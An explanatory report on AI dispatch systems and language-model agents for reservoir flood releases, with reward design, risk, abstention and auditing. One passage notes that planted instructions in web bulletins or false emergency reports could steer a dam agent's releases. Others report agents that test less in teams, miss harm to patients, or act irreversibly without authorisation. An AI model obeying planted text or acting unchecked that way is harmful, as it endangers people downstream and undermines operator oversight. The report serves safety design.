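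A single platform covers all 34 medium and large reservoirs in Ningbo, according to *从“经验估判”向“数据驱动”转变 宁波34座大中型水库有了“智慧大脑”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It forecasts hourly rain over each reservoir's catchment for the next 72 hours, runs the forecast through a flood model and produces several release plans. One dispatcher said that the system suggests a pre-release when the forecast for the next 24 hours exceeds 100 mm, and that staff now compare plans instead of facing a hard choice.

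This is a bigger change than it sounds, because whoever set the 100 mm threshold has already made part of the hard choice of whether to release any water at all. As in Japan's guideline, the trigger is an amount of rain with no probability attached.

The forecasts can also justify holding water. When the year's 30th typhoon approached in October, the reservoirs were fairly low, and dispatchers decided to keep as much of the rain as they safely could. By 25 October the 34 reservoirs had gained almost 40 million cubic metres (about 32,000 acre-feet) and were nearly 70 percent full.

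Ningbo has also built what it calls a flood-control agent, which passed its provincial review on 23 October 2026. 凤凰网's *秒级响应！“防汛智能体”来了 这一宁波自研的AI工具前天通过省级验收* (2026) describes a technician typing a request in ordinary language and getting a joint plan for two reservoirs on the same river within seconds, a task that used to take dispatchers about 20 minutes. In a trial during Typhoon Dolphin in August, the agent's forecasts of the highest water level at 15 stations were off by less than 0.20 metres on average.

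That error is small, but 凤凰网 doesn't give the lead time, and it is much easier to forecast a peak accurately an hour ahead than a day ahead. The published accounts of Ningbo's systems also rely on the people who built or run them. None compares the releases with what the same dispatchers would have done without the software, so nobody can yet tell how much water it has saved or how much flood damage it has prevented.

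### China's wider programme

Ningbo's tools are part of a national effort to build digital twins, which are computer copies of rivers and dams that engineers use to test a release before making it. *KI-Technologie verändert Chinas Hochwasserbekämpfung* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster CRI, describes one such system in the Pearl River basin that simulates 72 hours of flooding in three minutes. It also reports that the water ministry's forecasters issued 549,000 flood forecasts and 2,437 water-level warnings between the start of the 2026 flood season and late July.

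CRI also credits the technology with helping to hold back more than 81 billion cubic metres of floodwater in recent years. Reservoirs with empty flood pools hold back water with or without a digital twin, so most of that total is probably due to the dams themselves.

The ministry has its own language model for water management, called Shangshan. In August 2026 it became the first in the sector to pass China's registration process for generative AI, and the ministry already uses it in flood control, according to China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026). Internet regulators reviewed it under general rules for generative AI services, so the approval doesn't show that the model gives good advice about dams.

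In July 2026, a hydropower company on the Yalong River in Sichuan launched a model that plans water, wind and solar power together. Xinhua's *China unveils first AI operation model for large-scale clean energy base* (2026) says it "adjusts reservoir operations in real time", which suggests the model runs the dams. Xinhua's Chinese report, *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官* (2026), quotes the project's technical lead, Zhou Yu, as saying the model does the fast calculation and professionals make the final decision. The Chinese report is more specific and probably the accurate one.

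The company also says the model extends useful river forecasts from about 10 days to 60. The longer forecasts may help operators plan power sales, but operators shouldn't pre-release water for a particular storm 60 days away, because even Lake Mendocino's five-day forecasts miss much of the variation in daily inflow.

### Ponds that drain themselves

Stormwater ponds collect runoff from roofs and roads and release it slowly. Clean Water Services, a utility in Oregon, fitted two of them with automatic controls in 2016. *Real Time Controls of Stormwater Facilities in Oregon* (Nelson and Poresky, 2026) describes how the controls work. Software combines water-level readings with weather forecasts and prepares the pond before a storm. During the storm, the software recalculates the lowest safe release every minute. It does all this without a person approving each step. The utility has since added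 two more projects and plans others.

The logic can be very simple. *Real Time Adaptive Control (RTAC) for Stormwater Management*, a study of sites in Brisbane and Sydney, describes a program that switches between three modes, including monitoring and pre-release. A presentation by the engineer Mark Thomasson shows that Smart Pond, a system he helped design, has a setting for the threshold chance of rain. This resembles the cost-loss rule, except that an engineer picks the number once and the system then uses it for years. Because rain is much more common than flooding, a low threshold will produce many false alarms.

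Reported results vary widely. The figures below come from a 2026 training session for public works engineers in North Carolina (APWA NC, *Open Source Real-Time Control for Flooding and Water Quality*), the company that supplies the software for the Oregon ponds (Opti, 2017), and a trade magazine article (*Pond Retrofit Brings Data Shift to Vermont*).

| System | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
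| Rainwater harvesting, North Carolina | Peak flow 8% lower, runoff volume 32% lower, 10% more water kept | Results presented to engineers |
| Six-acre-foot pond, Oregon | Wet-weather volume 60% lower, peak flow 30% lower in large events | Supplier's figures |
| Pond in Burlington, Vermont | Peak flow up to 80% lower in a 1-year storm | Computer model |

The North Carolina result is the least dramatic but the most useful here. The system's owners faced a smaller version of Lake Mendocino's problem. They wanted to keep water for later use and also have room for the next storm, and the system did better at both.

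Forecast errors do little harm at the scale of a stormwater pond. ENR's *Public-Private Link Automates Stormwater Pond Management* describes a storm on 10 June at a port where the pond was holding 190,000 cubic feet of water. The volume rose to 226,000 cubic feet, an increase of less than one acre-foot, and Thomasson said more rain may have fallen than forecast. Lake Mendocino holds about 19,000 times as much water at its spillway as the Oregon pond in the table, and a pond drained for a storm that never arrives can refill in the next heavy shower.

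Even so, few towns have adopted the technology. Naughton, Sharior and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to Real-Time Control of Stormwater Systems*, surveyed stormwater engineers in Wisconsin, and only 6 of the 47 who replied had automatic controls in their communities. Respondents worried most about cost and maintenance, then about uncertain performance and whether regulators would credit the improvement. Only 7 percent of those contacted replied, so the true share could be quite different. If automation has spread slowly where mistakes do so little harm, it will probably spread more slowly at large dams.

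### Language models as operators

Researchers have gone further with AI operators than reservoir managers have, but mostly in simulation. In *Can large language models replicate human decision-making in water system management?*, Arnold, Giuliani and Castelletti (2025) had a language model decide each month how much water a simulated reservoir should supply downstream. Without any worked examples, the model hedged by supplying a little less than people wanted in some months to reduce the risk of a severe shortage later.

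The team compared it with dynamic programming, a standard method that works backwards from the last month to find the best release for every possible lake level. The language model sometimes had smaller shortages, particularly when conditions changed. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the inflows its designers assume, so it can do worse when the real inflows differ. The result supports the language model's flexibility, but doesn't show that it calculates better. The simulation also had no floods to manage, and monthly decisions leave out what makes pre-release hard.

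Yan and Hao's *Agentic AI for Reservoir Flood Dispatching* (2026) does deal with floods. In their design, language models interpret the dispatcher's request and reason about strategy, while separate agents calculate inflow, gate discharge, storage and downstream risk. An optimiser then looks for plans in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Keeping the calculations separate from the language models is sensible, since language models can make arithmetic mistakes and the physical calculations have known formulas. But the four objectives are dam safety, ecological loss, downstream risk and operational complexity, which leaves out the water lost in a false alarm. A system that ignores that loss will tend to release too much. Yan and Hao tried the design only on an illustrative case.

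In Fu, Lin and Xiong (2026), in *MARLIN*, every reservoir has its own agent, which learns by reinforcement learning and coordinates with its neighbours through three rules taken from flocks of starlings. One rule rewards similar releases, another rewards different ones, and a third keeps enough water in the river for wildlife. The rule for different releases uses a penalty:

penalty = exp(−x² ÷ ρ²)

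Here x is the difference between two neighbours' releases, and ρ sets how quickly the penalty falls as x grows. Identical releases get the full penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.37 when they differ by ρ and 0.02 when they differ by 2ρ.

A language model sets the weights on the three rules after processing weather alerts, official bulletins, news and social media. In the dry season the weights are 0.6 for similarity, 0.1 for difference and 0.3 for wildlife. When a storm approaches, they change to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

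Fu and colleagues trained the agents on data from 2019 to 2023 and simulated 2024. With the language model, the system took 3.7 hours on average to respond to major events, compared with 12.8 hours for the alternatives. Their claim that the system prevented infrastructure failures for 2.1 million people in a Texas winter storm needs caution, because this happened only in a simulation and none of the three river systems they simulated runs through Texas. They also acknowledge that few water managers have evaluated the system's decisions.

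Frontline testing has only just begun. Shan, Yang and colleagues (2026) are testing a flood-forecasting agent in one catchment and call the first results promising (*Is it ready to apply Large Language Models to frontline hydro practice?*). The agent helps forecasters but doesn't decide releases.

### What changes when an agent decides

Faster calculation, the most advertised difference, helps little at a large lake because the outlet limits how quickly water can be released. At Lake Mendocino, saving 20 minutes of calculation would let an operator release about 55 more acre-feet at 2,000 cfs, roughly half a percent of a 10,000 acre-foot pre-release. Speed is more useful for comparing many plans across several dams, or on short, steep rivers that rise within hours.

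A system that refreshes its advice every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day, more than a dispatcher can examine carefully. If the dispatcher approves them by habit, the city has in effect let the software move the gates.

Software can also repeat one mistake at many dams. Suppose three dams stand above a town that floods only if all three release too much at once, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so. If the errors are independent, the chance of a flood is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If one program controls all three and makes the same errors at each, the chance is 1 in 20, although the average number of bad releases is the same.

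Human operators fall somewhere in between, because they often share a forecast but interpret it differently. *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators combine formal guide curves with their own judgment. NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* reports that language models often match human accuracy without the natural variability of human choices, and can react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation.

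Giving every dam its own agent has drawbacks too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports four simulations in which several users' agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the results were worse than when one agent served everybody, though a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped the agents that shared a budget. Dams on the same river similarly share the channel below them. A single agent for the whole river avoids conflicts over the channel but can spread one error to every dam, while separate agents are less likely to spread an error but can conflict over the channel.

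Text is another new source of error. A river gauge can fail, but a stranger can't change its reading by posting a message. In MARLIN, text describing an emergency such as a chemical spill immediately activates a stored set of weights, so a false report could alter releases across a whole network before anyone checked it. All seven events in the simulation were real disruptions, so it didn't test the effect of false reports. Someone could also plant instructions in a web page or bulletin for the language model to follow.

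Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. The courts in the Wivenhoe case could identify four engineers who had decided together, but an agent's release might depend on one company's weather model, another's language model and a third's dispatch software. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on a law journal's blog, argues that the emerging liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent, while companies already combine agents from different suppliers.

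### Agents in teams check less

Splitting the work among agents can also make each of them less careful. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case was fatal and an unnecessary treatment was expensive. The instructions asked for at least 95 percent of cases caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice.

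With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With two weaker models, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't test a team on one job and assume it will do as well on another.

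Srinivasan and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' records. Agents in teams each did their own part, but none took charge of the whole. They tested the finished program less often, noticed the harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, averaged over the models, a team with both measures scored 32 points higher than an ordinary team, and a single agent scored 24 points higher than an ordinary team. The study used only Claude models, and none of the agents controlled machinery, so the size of the effect at a dam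 is unknown. But a design like Yan and Hao's, with separate agents for inflow, gates and downstream risk, divides the work in the same way.

The written requirements that helped on the sepsis task would need some changes at a reservoir. They worked by making agents more cautious, which clearly meant treating more patients. At a dam, one cautious agent might release water to avoid a flood while another held it to avoid a shortage. A safety lead would need the priorities and the accepted chance of overfilling in writing, and the Wivenhoe manual showed how much trouble ambiguous instructions can cause.

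## How could an AI agent learn when to act, wait or ask?

In reinforcement learning, a program's priorities come from its reward, the score it is trained to increase. Whoever writes the reward for a dam-operating agent decides how much water the agent will risk losing to avoid a flood.

### Pricing water, floods and sudden releases

A simple reward for one flood season, in dollars, could be:

reward = −(a × water lost + b × flood damage + c × sudden change in release)

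Here a is the penalty per acre-foot of water lost, b is the weight on each dollar of damage, and c is the penalty for raising or cutting the release faster than a gentle rate. Water lost should mean how much less water the lake holds at the end of the refill season than a simulated lake that made no pre-release. If the penalty instead covered all the water that leaves the outlet, the agent would be penalized even when the storm replaced that water.

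These weights set the threshold for acting. If a pre-release of 10,000 acre-feet would avoid $38 million of damage and the water is valued at $200 an acre-foot, the formula for a reservoir that refills gives the familiar threshold of 5 percent.

| Weights | Chance of a storm that justifies releasing |
|---|---|
| Water at $200 an acre-foot, damage at full value | 5% |
| Water at $1,000 an acre-foot | 21% |
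| Damage at half value | 9.5% |
| An extra $1 million for opening the gates suddenly | 7.5% |

Doubling every weight doesn't change the best policy, because only the ratios between the weights matter. The penalty for sudden changes also encourages the agent to start releases early, because it can avoid the penalty by opening the gates slowly. Some limits should be enforced outside the reward. If operators must never cut the flow by more than 100 cfs an hour, the gate controls can block a faster cut regardless of the reward.

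The discount rate, a less visible setting, can also move the threshold. Reinforcement learning programs usually give a loss less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 percent a day, a water shortage 180 days away counts for 16 percent of its value, while a flood eight days away counts for 92 percent. This lowers the threshold from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent, so the agent will release water on very weak forecasts even though nobody chose the lower threshold.

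### The reward in a published dam simulator

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulators for testing reinforcement learning on realistic problems. One of them, DamEnv, models Lake Como in northern Italy. Once a day the agent chooses how much water to release, and its reward is a weighted sum of five penalties, with weights the user can set.

| Penalty | Size |
|---|---|
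| Unmet demand | The shortfall in the release |
| Overflow | 1 if the lake rises past a set level |
| Very low lake | 1 if the lake falls below a set level |
| Wasted water | The release above that day's demand |
| Impossible request | The square of the gap between the requested and the possible release |

The agent trained on 52 years of records and ran the lake for another 13 years. It scored better than four simple rules and avoided overflows much more often, but the rules were weak baselines. One released a random amount of water, and another always released the maximum.

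The same arithmetic gives DamEnv's threshold for a pre-release. Suppose that one day of releasing 100 cubic metres a second more than users need would prevent one day of overflow. If the weights are equal, the agent loses 100 points for the release and 1 for the overflow, so it should never make the release. For a threshold of 5 percent, the weight on overflow must be 2,000 times the weight on wasted water. The penalty for waste applies on the day of the release, even if a storm refills the lake a week later.

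The overflow penalty is 1 whether the lake is a centimetre or a metre too high, so once an overflow is certain, the agent gains nothing that day by making it smaller. Changing the weights cannot fix this. The reward also has no term for downstream damage or sudden releases.

DamEnv's agent also can't learn to pre-release for a particular storm, because its only inputs are the lake level, recent demand and the time of year. At best it can learn something like a guide curve, which suits a simulator meant mainly to test how well algorithms meet daily demand. In *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies*, Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues (2025) train dam policies on forecasts with different lead times, partly to find out which ones are worth using.

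### Why a good average can hide a disaster

Even with well-chosen prices in its reward, an agent can learn to accept rare disasters, because training usually maximises the average reward. Suppose a bold release rule costs nothing in 99 of 100 equally likely winters and $100 million in the other, an average of $1 million per winter. A cautious rule loses $1.2 million of water every winter. An agent trained to maximise average reward will choose the bold rule.

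One remedy is to use conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst five winters in 100, it is $20 million under the bold rule and $1.2 million under the cautious one. Designers can tell the agent to reduce this figure, or to maximise its average reward while keeping the figure below a limit.

If $100 million covers all the harm, a government with hundreds of dams would save money by using the bold rule everywhere. But a town below one dam can't spread its losses over hundreds of others. The bold rule is also cheaper only if the disaster happens in fewer than 1.2 winters per 100, and no reservoir has enough records to tell 1.0 from 1.3. This second objection is the stronger one for a dam, since it holds even for people who care only about averages.

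*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of caution into an agent that plans from probabilistic forecasts. The agent keeps a set of possible models of its environment, with a probability for each. It draws one at random, simulates what could follow each action, and ranks the actions by the average of their worst results. After acting, it compares what happened with the forecasts and updates the probabilities.

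Koren and colleagues tested the method on share trading and on ordering stock for a clothing retailer. In the trading test, the largest fall in the portfolio's value was 5.1 percent, against 12.1 percent for the rival method with the next-best balance of return and risk. When they removed the focus on worst outcomes, the method's balance of return and risk got worse, and the retailer met less of its customers' demand.

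The method can also enforce a chance constraint, or hard limit on risk. Koren and colleagues switched this off in both tests, so their results don't show how well it works. Any such limit would also be less reliable if the forecast ranges were too narrow, as theirs were for the share index. Ranges that should have held 95 percent of outcomes held 90.2 percent, so outcomes fell outside them about twice as often as the agent expected. With similar errors, a dam agent that accepted a 5 percent forecast chance of overfilling might face a chance of about 10 percent.

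Reservoir engineers have tested chance constraints more directly. In *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Cohn, Qi and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of dams on the Lower Columbia River, where forecasts of the inflow to a lower dam get worse as the dam above releases more. Compared with a program that ignored this effect, one that accounted for it when choosing releases reduced breaches of the reservoir limits by up to 34.2 percent and generated up to 12.8 gigawatt-hours more electricity in a year. An agent in charge of several dams therefore needs a simulator in which its own releases change the forecast errors.

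Cohn and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning does not explicitly guarantee that a reservoir will stay within its limits with a chosen probability. One way to address this is to have a separate program check each release the trained agent proposes against that constraint.

### Making forecasts for floods that never had one

An agent can't learn about the worst winters if its training data contain none. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, tuned a release rule for 14 Californian reservoirs on forecasts from 2013 to 2023. The rule had only three adjustable numbers: how many days ahead to accept no risk, how fast the accepted risk then rises, and how much to raise the normal storage limit. On average it increased storage by 8.1 percent of capacity, with most of the gain in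 a few years. Even this simple rule overfitted when the training years had no large flood, and a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers could overfit far more.

River records often go back further than forecasts do, and engineers can scale up an old flood to make a larger one. What they lack is a forecast for it. Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, describe a way to make one:

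1. Take the river flow for the 15 days that need a forecast.
2. Search the years that have hindcasts for the 30 stretches of 15 days with the most similar flow, and draw one of them at random.
3. Take the ensemble forecast that the hindcast gives for that stretch.
4. For each day, multiply every member by the flow in the new stretch divided by the flow in the old one.

Suppose the new flood reaches 12,000 cfs on day 4 and the matching stretch reached 8,000. Multiplying the old forecast members by the ratio, 1.5, turns 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 cfs into 7,500, 10,500 and 15,000. Each member's error stays the same relative to the size of the flood, so if most members were too low for the old storm, most are too low for the new one.

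Each draw can pick a different stretch with a different error, so engineers can generate 100 forecasts for the same flood, some that predict it early and some that nearly miss it. The tests of rare floods at Lake Mendocino used only one set of forecasts for each flood.

Brodeur and colleagues limit the scaling when the old flow was close to zero, because the ratio can become enormous. They also limit it when a huge flood falls near the end of the 15 days, because full scaling would make the forecast look more skilful than a real one would be that far ahead.

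The method also assumes that errors grow in proportion to the flood. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that this relationship changes with flood size in the hindcasts, which cover 1990 to 2019, but those years contain few very large floods. Synthetic forecasts can't include kinds of error that never occurred in those years, no matter how many an engineer generates.

### The Lake Oroville test

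In 2026 Taylor and others from the same group used synthetic forecasts to compare release rules at Lake Oroville. They asked how large a flood pool operators would need to get safely through the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017, and through versions of those floods scaled up to 100-year, 200-year and 300-year size. A rule that needs a smaller pool leaves more room to store water.

They compared the three rules described earlier (EFO, model predictive control and the rule based on total inflow) on the real hindcasts and then on 100 synthetic versions. As benchmarks, they also simulated an operator with perfect 14-day forecasts and one whose forecasts had no skill.

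With perfect forecasts, the operator needed almost no flood pool for a flood of any size. For floods smaller than the 300-year flood, nearly all the rules needed a much smaller pool than Oroville has today. The inflow rule uses forecasts for only the next five days, so it needed a larger pool than EFO or model predictive control, but it was less sensitive to forecast errors.

Model predictive control did well on the real hindcasts at every scaled size. But CW3E reports that its results varied much more than those of the other rules across the 100 synthetic forecasts. The hindcasts contain only one set of errors that the forecasters might have made, and the method happened to suit that set, so anyone who tested it only on the historical record would have overrated it.

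The group also tuned EFO's curve on all the hindcasts, on hindcasts without particular extreme floods, and on synthetic forecasts. The version tuned on synthetic forecasts was the most robust to changes in forecast errors. The group tested it on a separate set of synthetic forecasts, but the same method produced both sets, so the test can't reveal a weakness in that method.

The penalty weight on drawing the lake down often mattered more than the choice of rule. Lowering it makes the rule more averse to floods, because a low lake is then penalized less. The best setting also depended on the storm, since the four floods gave different results even when the group scaled them all to the 200-year size.

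With a low enough weight, leaving the largest historical flood out of training did no harm. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that training data need large floods, but a designer's caution can probably make up for some of the missing data. If the weight already makes the rule strongly avoid floods, training on a disaster should improve it less.

Releasing water early posed little risk to supply at Oroville because even the largest drawdown was well below the inflow still to come that year. CW3E warns that the risk could be greater at a reservoir with less reliable late-season inflow.

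### Teaching software agents to hold back

A trained release rule chooses how much water to release. An agent built on a language model can also look for more information or ask a person, and researchers have begun to study how well such agents choose among these options. The three studies below used software tasks, such as booking travel or deleting files, and none of the agents controlled physical equipment.

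The records that agents leave behind show what happened after the action they took, but not what would have happened after another one. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, got round this by copying the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and trying every permitted type of action in a separate copy. The four types were asking the user, searching for information, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it can't. After that one step, the agent finished the task in its usual way. This gave 3,115 results, each with a score:

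score = success − λ × cost of the interaction − η × critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation, and λ and η are the weights. Liu, Jiao and colleagues then trained a small model, SURE-Act, to predict the scores and steer a larger agent towards the best type of action.

SURE-Act raised the agents' overall score on new kinds of task by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, though for two of the three agents the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. It helped only when it overrode the agent sparingly. When it did so at 93 percent of decision points, the score fell by 0.07. When it handed back control after proposing the same type of action three times in a row, it overrode 23 percent and the score rose by 0.03. Frequent overrides may have hurt partly because the training data recorded the effect of changing one step, not many in a row.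 Although SURE-Act raised overall scores, it also increased critical errors wherever the study reports them.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to stop. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25 percent.

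The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, the models acted in 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action, but held back in only 59.1 percent of the others. They were no better at holding back when the action would change something than when the task was only to write a report. The study covers models available by May 2026, so newer ones may do better.

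Two of the findings matter for a dam. Agents did worst when their sources conflicted, getting 28 percent of pairs right, and conflicting forecasts are routine before a storm. In tasks where the problem appeared only after work had begun, the agent had received the warning sign and carried on in 74 percent of the failures. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

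*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) puts a separate check between the agent and its actions. The check lists the explanations that still fit the evidence, for example that a folder holds temporary files or that someone has started using it for shared results. The agent may act only if the action is safe under every explanation. Otherwise it runs a harmless test, such as looking up who owns the folder, and if that doesn't show that the action is safe, it waits, asks a person or gives up.

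The guarantee is simple. If the true explanation is on the list, an action that is safe under all of them is safe. An unsafe action can get through only when the true explanation is missing, and Akewar and Ranjan calibrate the list on past cases so that this happens at most, say, 5 percent of the time. They tested the idea in a simulator with three to six explanations per case:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Gave up or deferred |
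|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest explanation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Test one explanation at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without tests | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two tests | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from running any test at all. SafeCommit's choice of test then roughly halved the remaining errors. The guarantee also weakens if the true explanation is not among those considered. When the simulator left it out in a tenth of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent.

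### Luck, delay and the price of a question

SafeCommit's rule would fail at a dam. In the February 1986 hindcast for Lake Mendocino, holding the water is dangerous if one of the 14 ensemble members that passed the threshold is right, and releasing it is wasteful if one of the other 47 is. No action is safe in all 61, so the agent would defer, which at a dam means holding the water. An agent can postpone deleting a file until someone answers, but a storm keeps approaching while a dam agent waits. The dam agent has to compare the harm from each choice, including doing nothing.

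Rewards can also teach an agent to wait too long. SURE-Act's critical errors and SafeCommit's unsafe actions are both things the agent did, not things it failed to do, which makes sense for software tasks where delay does little harm. At a dam, an agent penalized only for harm caused by its releases would never release water, just as an operator who expects little blame for a flood has a reason to hold water back. The reward must penalize flood damage equally whether the agent released too much water or too little.

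Learning from single outcomes also rewards luck. Liu, Jiao and colleagues ran each action once. When they repeated the process three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The problem would be worse for dam decisions, because storms are rare. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of a storm, releasing the water costs $1.8 million on average and holding it costs $3.8 million, yet holding turns out better nine times in ten. The table shows how often an agent would reach the wrong conclusion if it tried both choices in a number of simulated futures and compared the totals.

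| Simulated futures | Chance that holding looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 2% |

Considering more futures doesn't help if the training method optimizes for the wrong thing. SURE-Act learns partly by ranking pairs of actions, and Liu, Jiao and colleagues show that this can favor the action that wins more often over the one that is better on average. In this example, the ranking method on its own would favor holding, because the most common result is that holding is better by $2 million. But releasing is better by $2 million on average. Designers who want the best average outcome should train the agent on average outcomes.

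Asking a person is often sensible, but waiting for the answer costs more when the outlet is small. At Lake Mendocino, an operator releasing 2,000 cfs with 415 cfs flowing in clears about 1.3 percent of a 10,000 acre-foot space each hour. At the costs in the staged example, an agent with no time to spare loses about $26,000 if it stops for an hour to wait for an answer, and about $210,000 if it waits eight hours overnight. With a larger outlet or an earlier start, the same wait might cost nothing.

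The agent can avoid much of the delay caused by asking if it starts the release first. It would release water at the rate the forecast justifies, send the question, and close the gates if the person objects. This works when the early release is too small to endanger anyone downstream. If the question is whether people are camping on the riverbank, the agent has to wait for the answer before it opens the gates.

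### A proposed training design

The following design is a proposal based on these results. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The water authority sets the prices of lost water, flood damage and sudden releases, along with a limit on the average loss in the worst 5 percent of winters. Engineers work out the threshold that these prices imply, and operators confirm it before training starts.
2. Engineers collect real floods, scale some of them up, and generate at least 100 synthetic forecasts for each. They keep the largest floods and some of the forecasts out of training.
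3. At each decision point, the simulator tries several choices from the same starting state: hold, release part, release as much as the limits allow, ask while holding, and ask while releasing. It runs each choice through at least 100 futures and trains the agent on the average cost and the worst results.
4. A simulated operator answers the agent's questions after realistic delays, and sometimes not at all. The operator must know things that the agent doesn't, such as that a crew is working in the river. Otherwise the agent will correctly learn that asking is useless.
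5. Testers use pairs of situations that differ in one detail, as AgentAbstain does. In one the forecast chance of a storm is just above the threshold, and in the other it is just below. Other pairs add a broken gauge or a second forecast that disagrees.
6. A separate program checks every release against the limits of the outlet and the river. If the agent fails or loses contact with its operators, the dam falls back on a simple release rule that they agreed in advance, so that a failure doesn't turn into a decision to hold the water.

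The simulated operator is the weakest part of the simulation, because nobody has good data on how quickly and how well dam staff answer an agent's questions during a storm. Existing tests of agents also offer little help with the physical side. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots, and found that only five directly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions and only three directly test whether it checks the result.

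A dam may not need a learning agent. EFO and the inflow rule are much easier to understand, and Taylor's group made EFO more robust by tuning it on synthetic forecasts. An agent is more useful where the decision involves several dams, conflicting reports or a choice about whom to ask. Engineers should test the agent and the simple rules on the same floods and forecasts, held back from training, and operators should use a simple rule unless the agent clearly does better.

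## How could an agent's release decisions be audited?

Simulator tests show how an agent behaves before it runs a real dam. After that, someone also has to check its individual decisions, and judging them by their outcomes is unreliable.

In the earlier reservoir example, a false alarm wastes $2 million of water and a missed storm does $38 million of avoidable damage, so the threshold for releasing water is a 5 percent chance of a storm. One agent releases water when the forecast chance is 10 percent, and another holds it when the chance is 30 percent.

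| Decision | Storm comes | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Release at 10 percent (good decision) | Good result: no damage, and the lake refills | Bad result: $2 million of water lost |
| Hold at 30 percent (bad decision) | Bad result: $38 million of damage | Good result: no loss |

An auditor who looked only at results would usually pass the agent that made the bad decision, because that decision turns out well seven times in ten, while the good one turns out badly nine times in ten.

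Auditors can judge a decision more fairly by comparing the average cost of each choice, given the forecast at the time. By that measure, the first agent's release was $2 million better than holding, as in the earlier example. At 30 percent, holding costs $11.4 million on average and releasing costs $1.4 million, so the second agent's decision to hold was a $10 million mistake, even if the sky stayed clear.

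This comparison assumes the forecast probability is correct. If storms follow only 3 percent of the forecasts that give a 10 percent chance, releasing is the wrong choice each time, but an auditor can discover this only from results collected over many storms. The auditor therefore has to check whether the forecasts matched the results, as well as whether the decisions were right given the forecasts.

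### What a decision record must hold

A decision record is a copy of the forecast, the options and the choice, saved when the decision is made. The Wivenhoe courts had to reconstruct this information from situation reports and saved model runs, but a program can save it automatically. The table shows what a record might hold for the simulated release at Lake Mendocino on 8 February 1986, if an agent had proposed the release and a person had approved it.

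| Entry | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as issued | All 61 streamflow forecasts and their time of arrival | Weather services change their models, so a later rerun may give a different forecast |
| State of the lake | 95,842 acre-feet, with 415 cfs flowing in | A faulty gauge can explain a wrong release |
| Options considered | Hold; release 891 cfs because of day 8; release 1,936 cfs because of day 12 | The agent may have overlooked a better choice |
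| Threshold in force | Two of the 61 forecasts may pass 111,000 acre-feet on day 8 | The same release can be right under one threshold and wrong under another |
| Action | 1,936 cfs ordered, and the flow measured at the outlet | The gate may not have done what the agent ordered |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what was on the screen | A click four seconds after the proposal appeared is not a review |
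| Software | The versions of the agent and of the program that checks its releases | The auditor can run the decision again |

The agent also needs to log its decisions to hold water. If the log covers only releases, an auditor can find the false alarms but none of the misses. The records take little storage, since 61 forecasts with hourly values for 15 days come to about 22,000 numbers, or roughly 0.2 megabytes.

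Nine government agencies from seven countries made similar recommendations in US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, including dams. The agencies want operators to log the time, inputs and outputs of every AI system, and to identify the AI in the log separately from people and ordinary machines. Otherwise an auditor could not tell whether an agent or a dispatcher had opened a gate.

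The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving outside systems ongoing access to the network. If a separate program writes the log and sends it out this way, the agent can't alter the copy. The water authority should keep that copy for many years, because the Wivenhoe trial began almost seven years after the flood.

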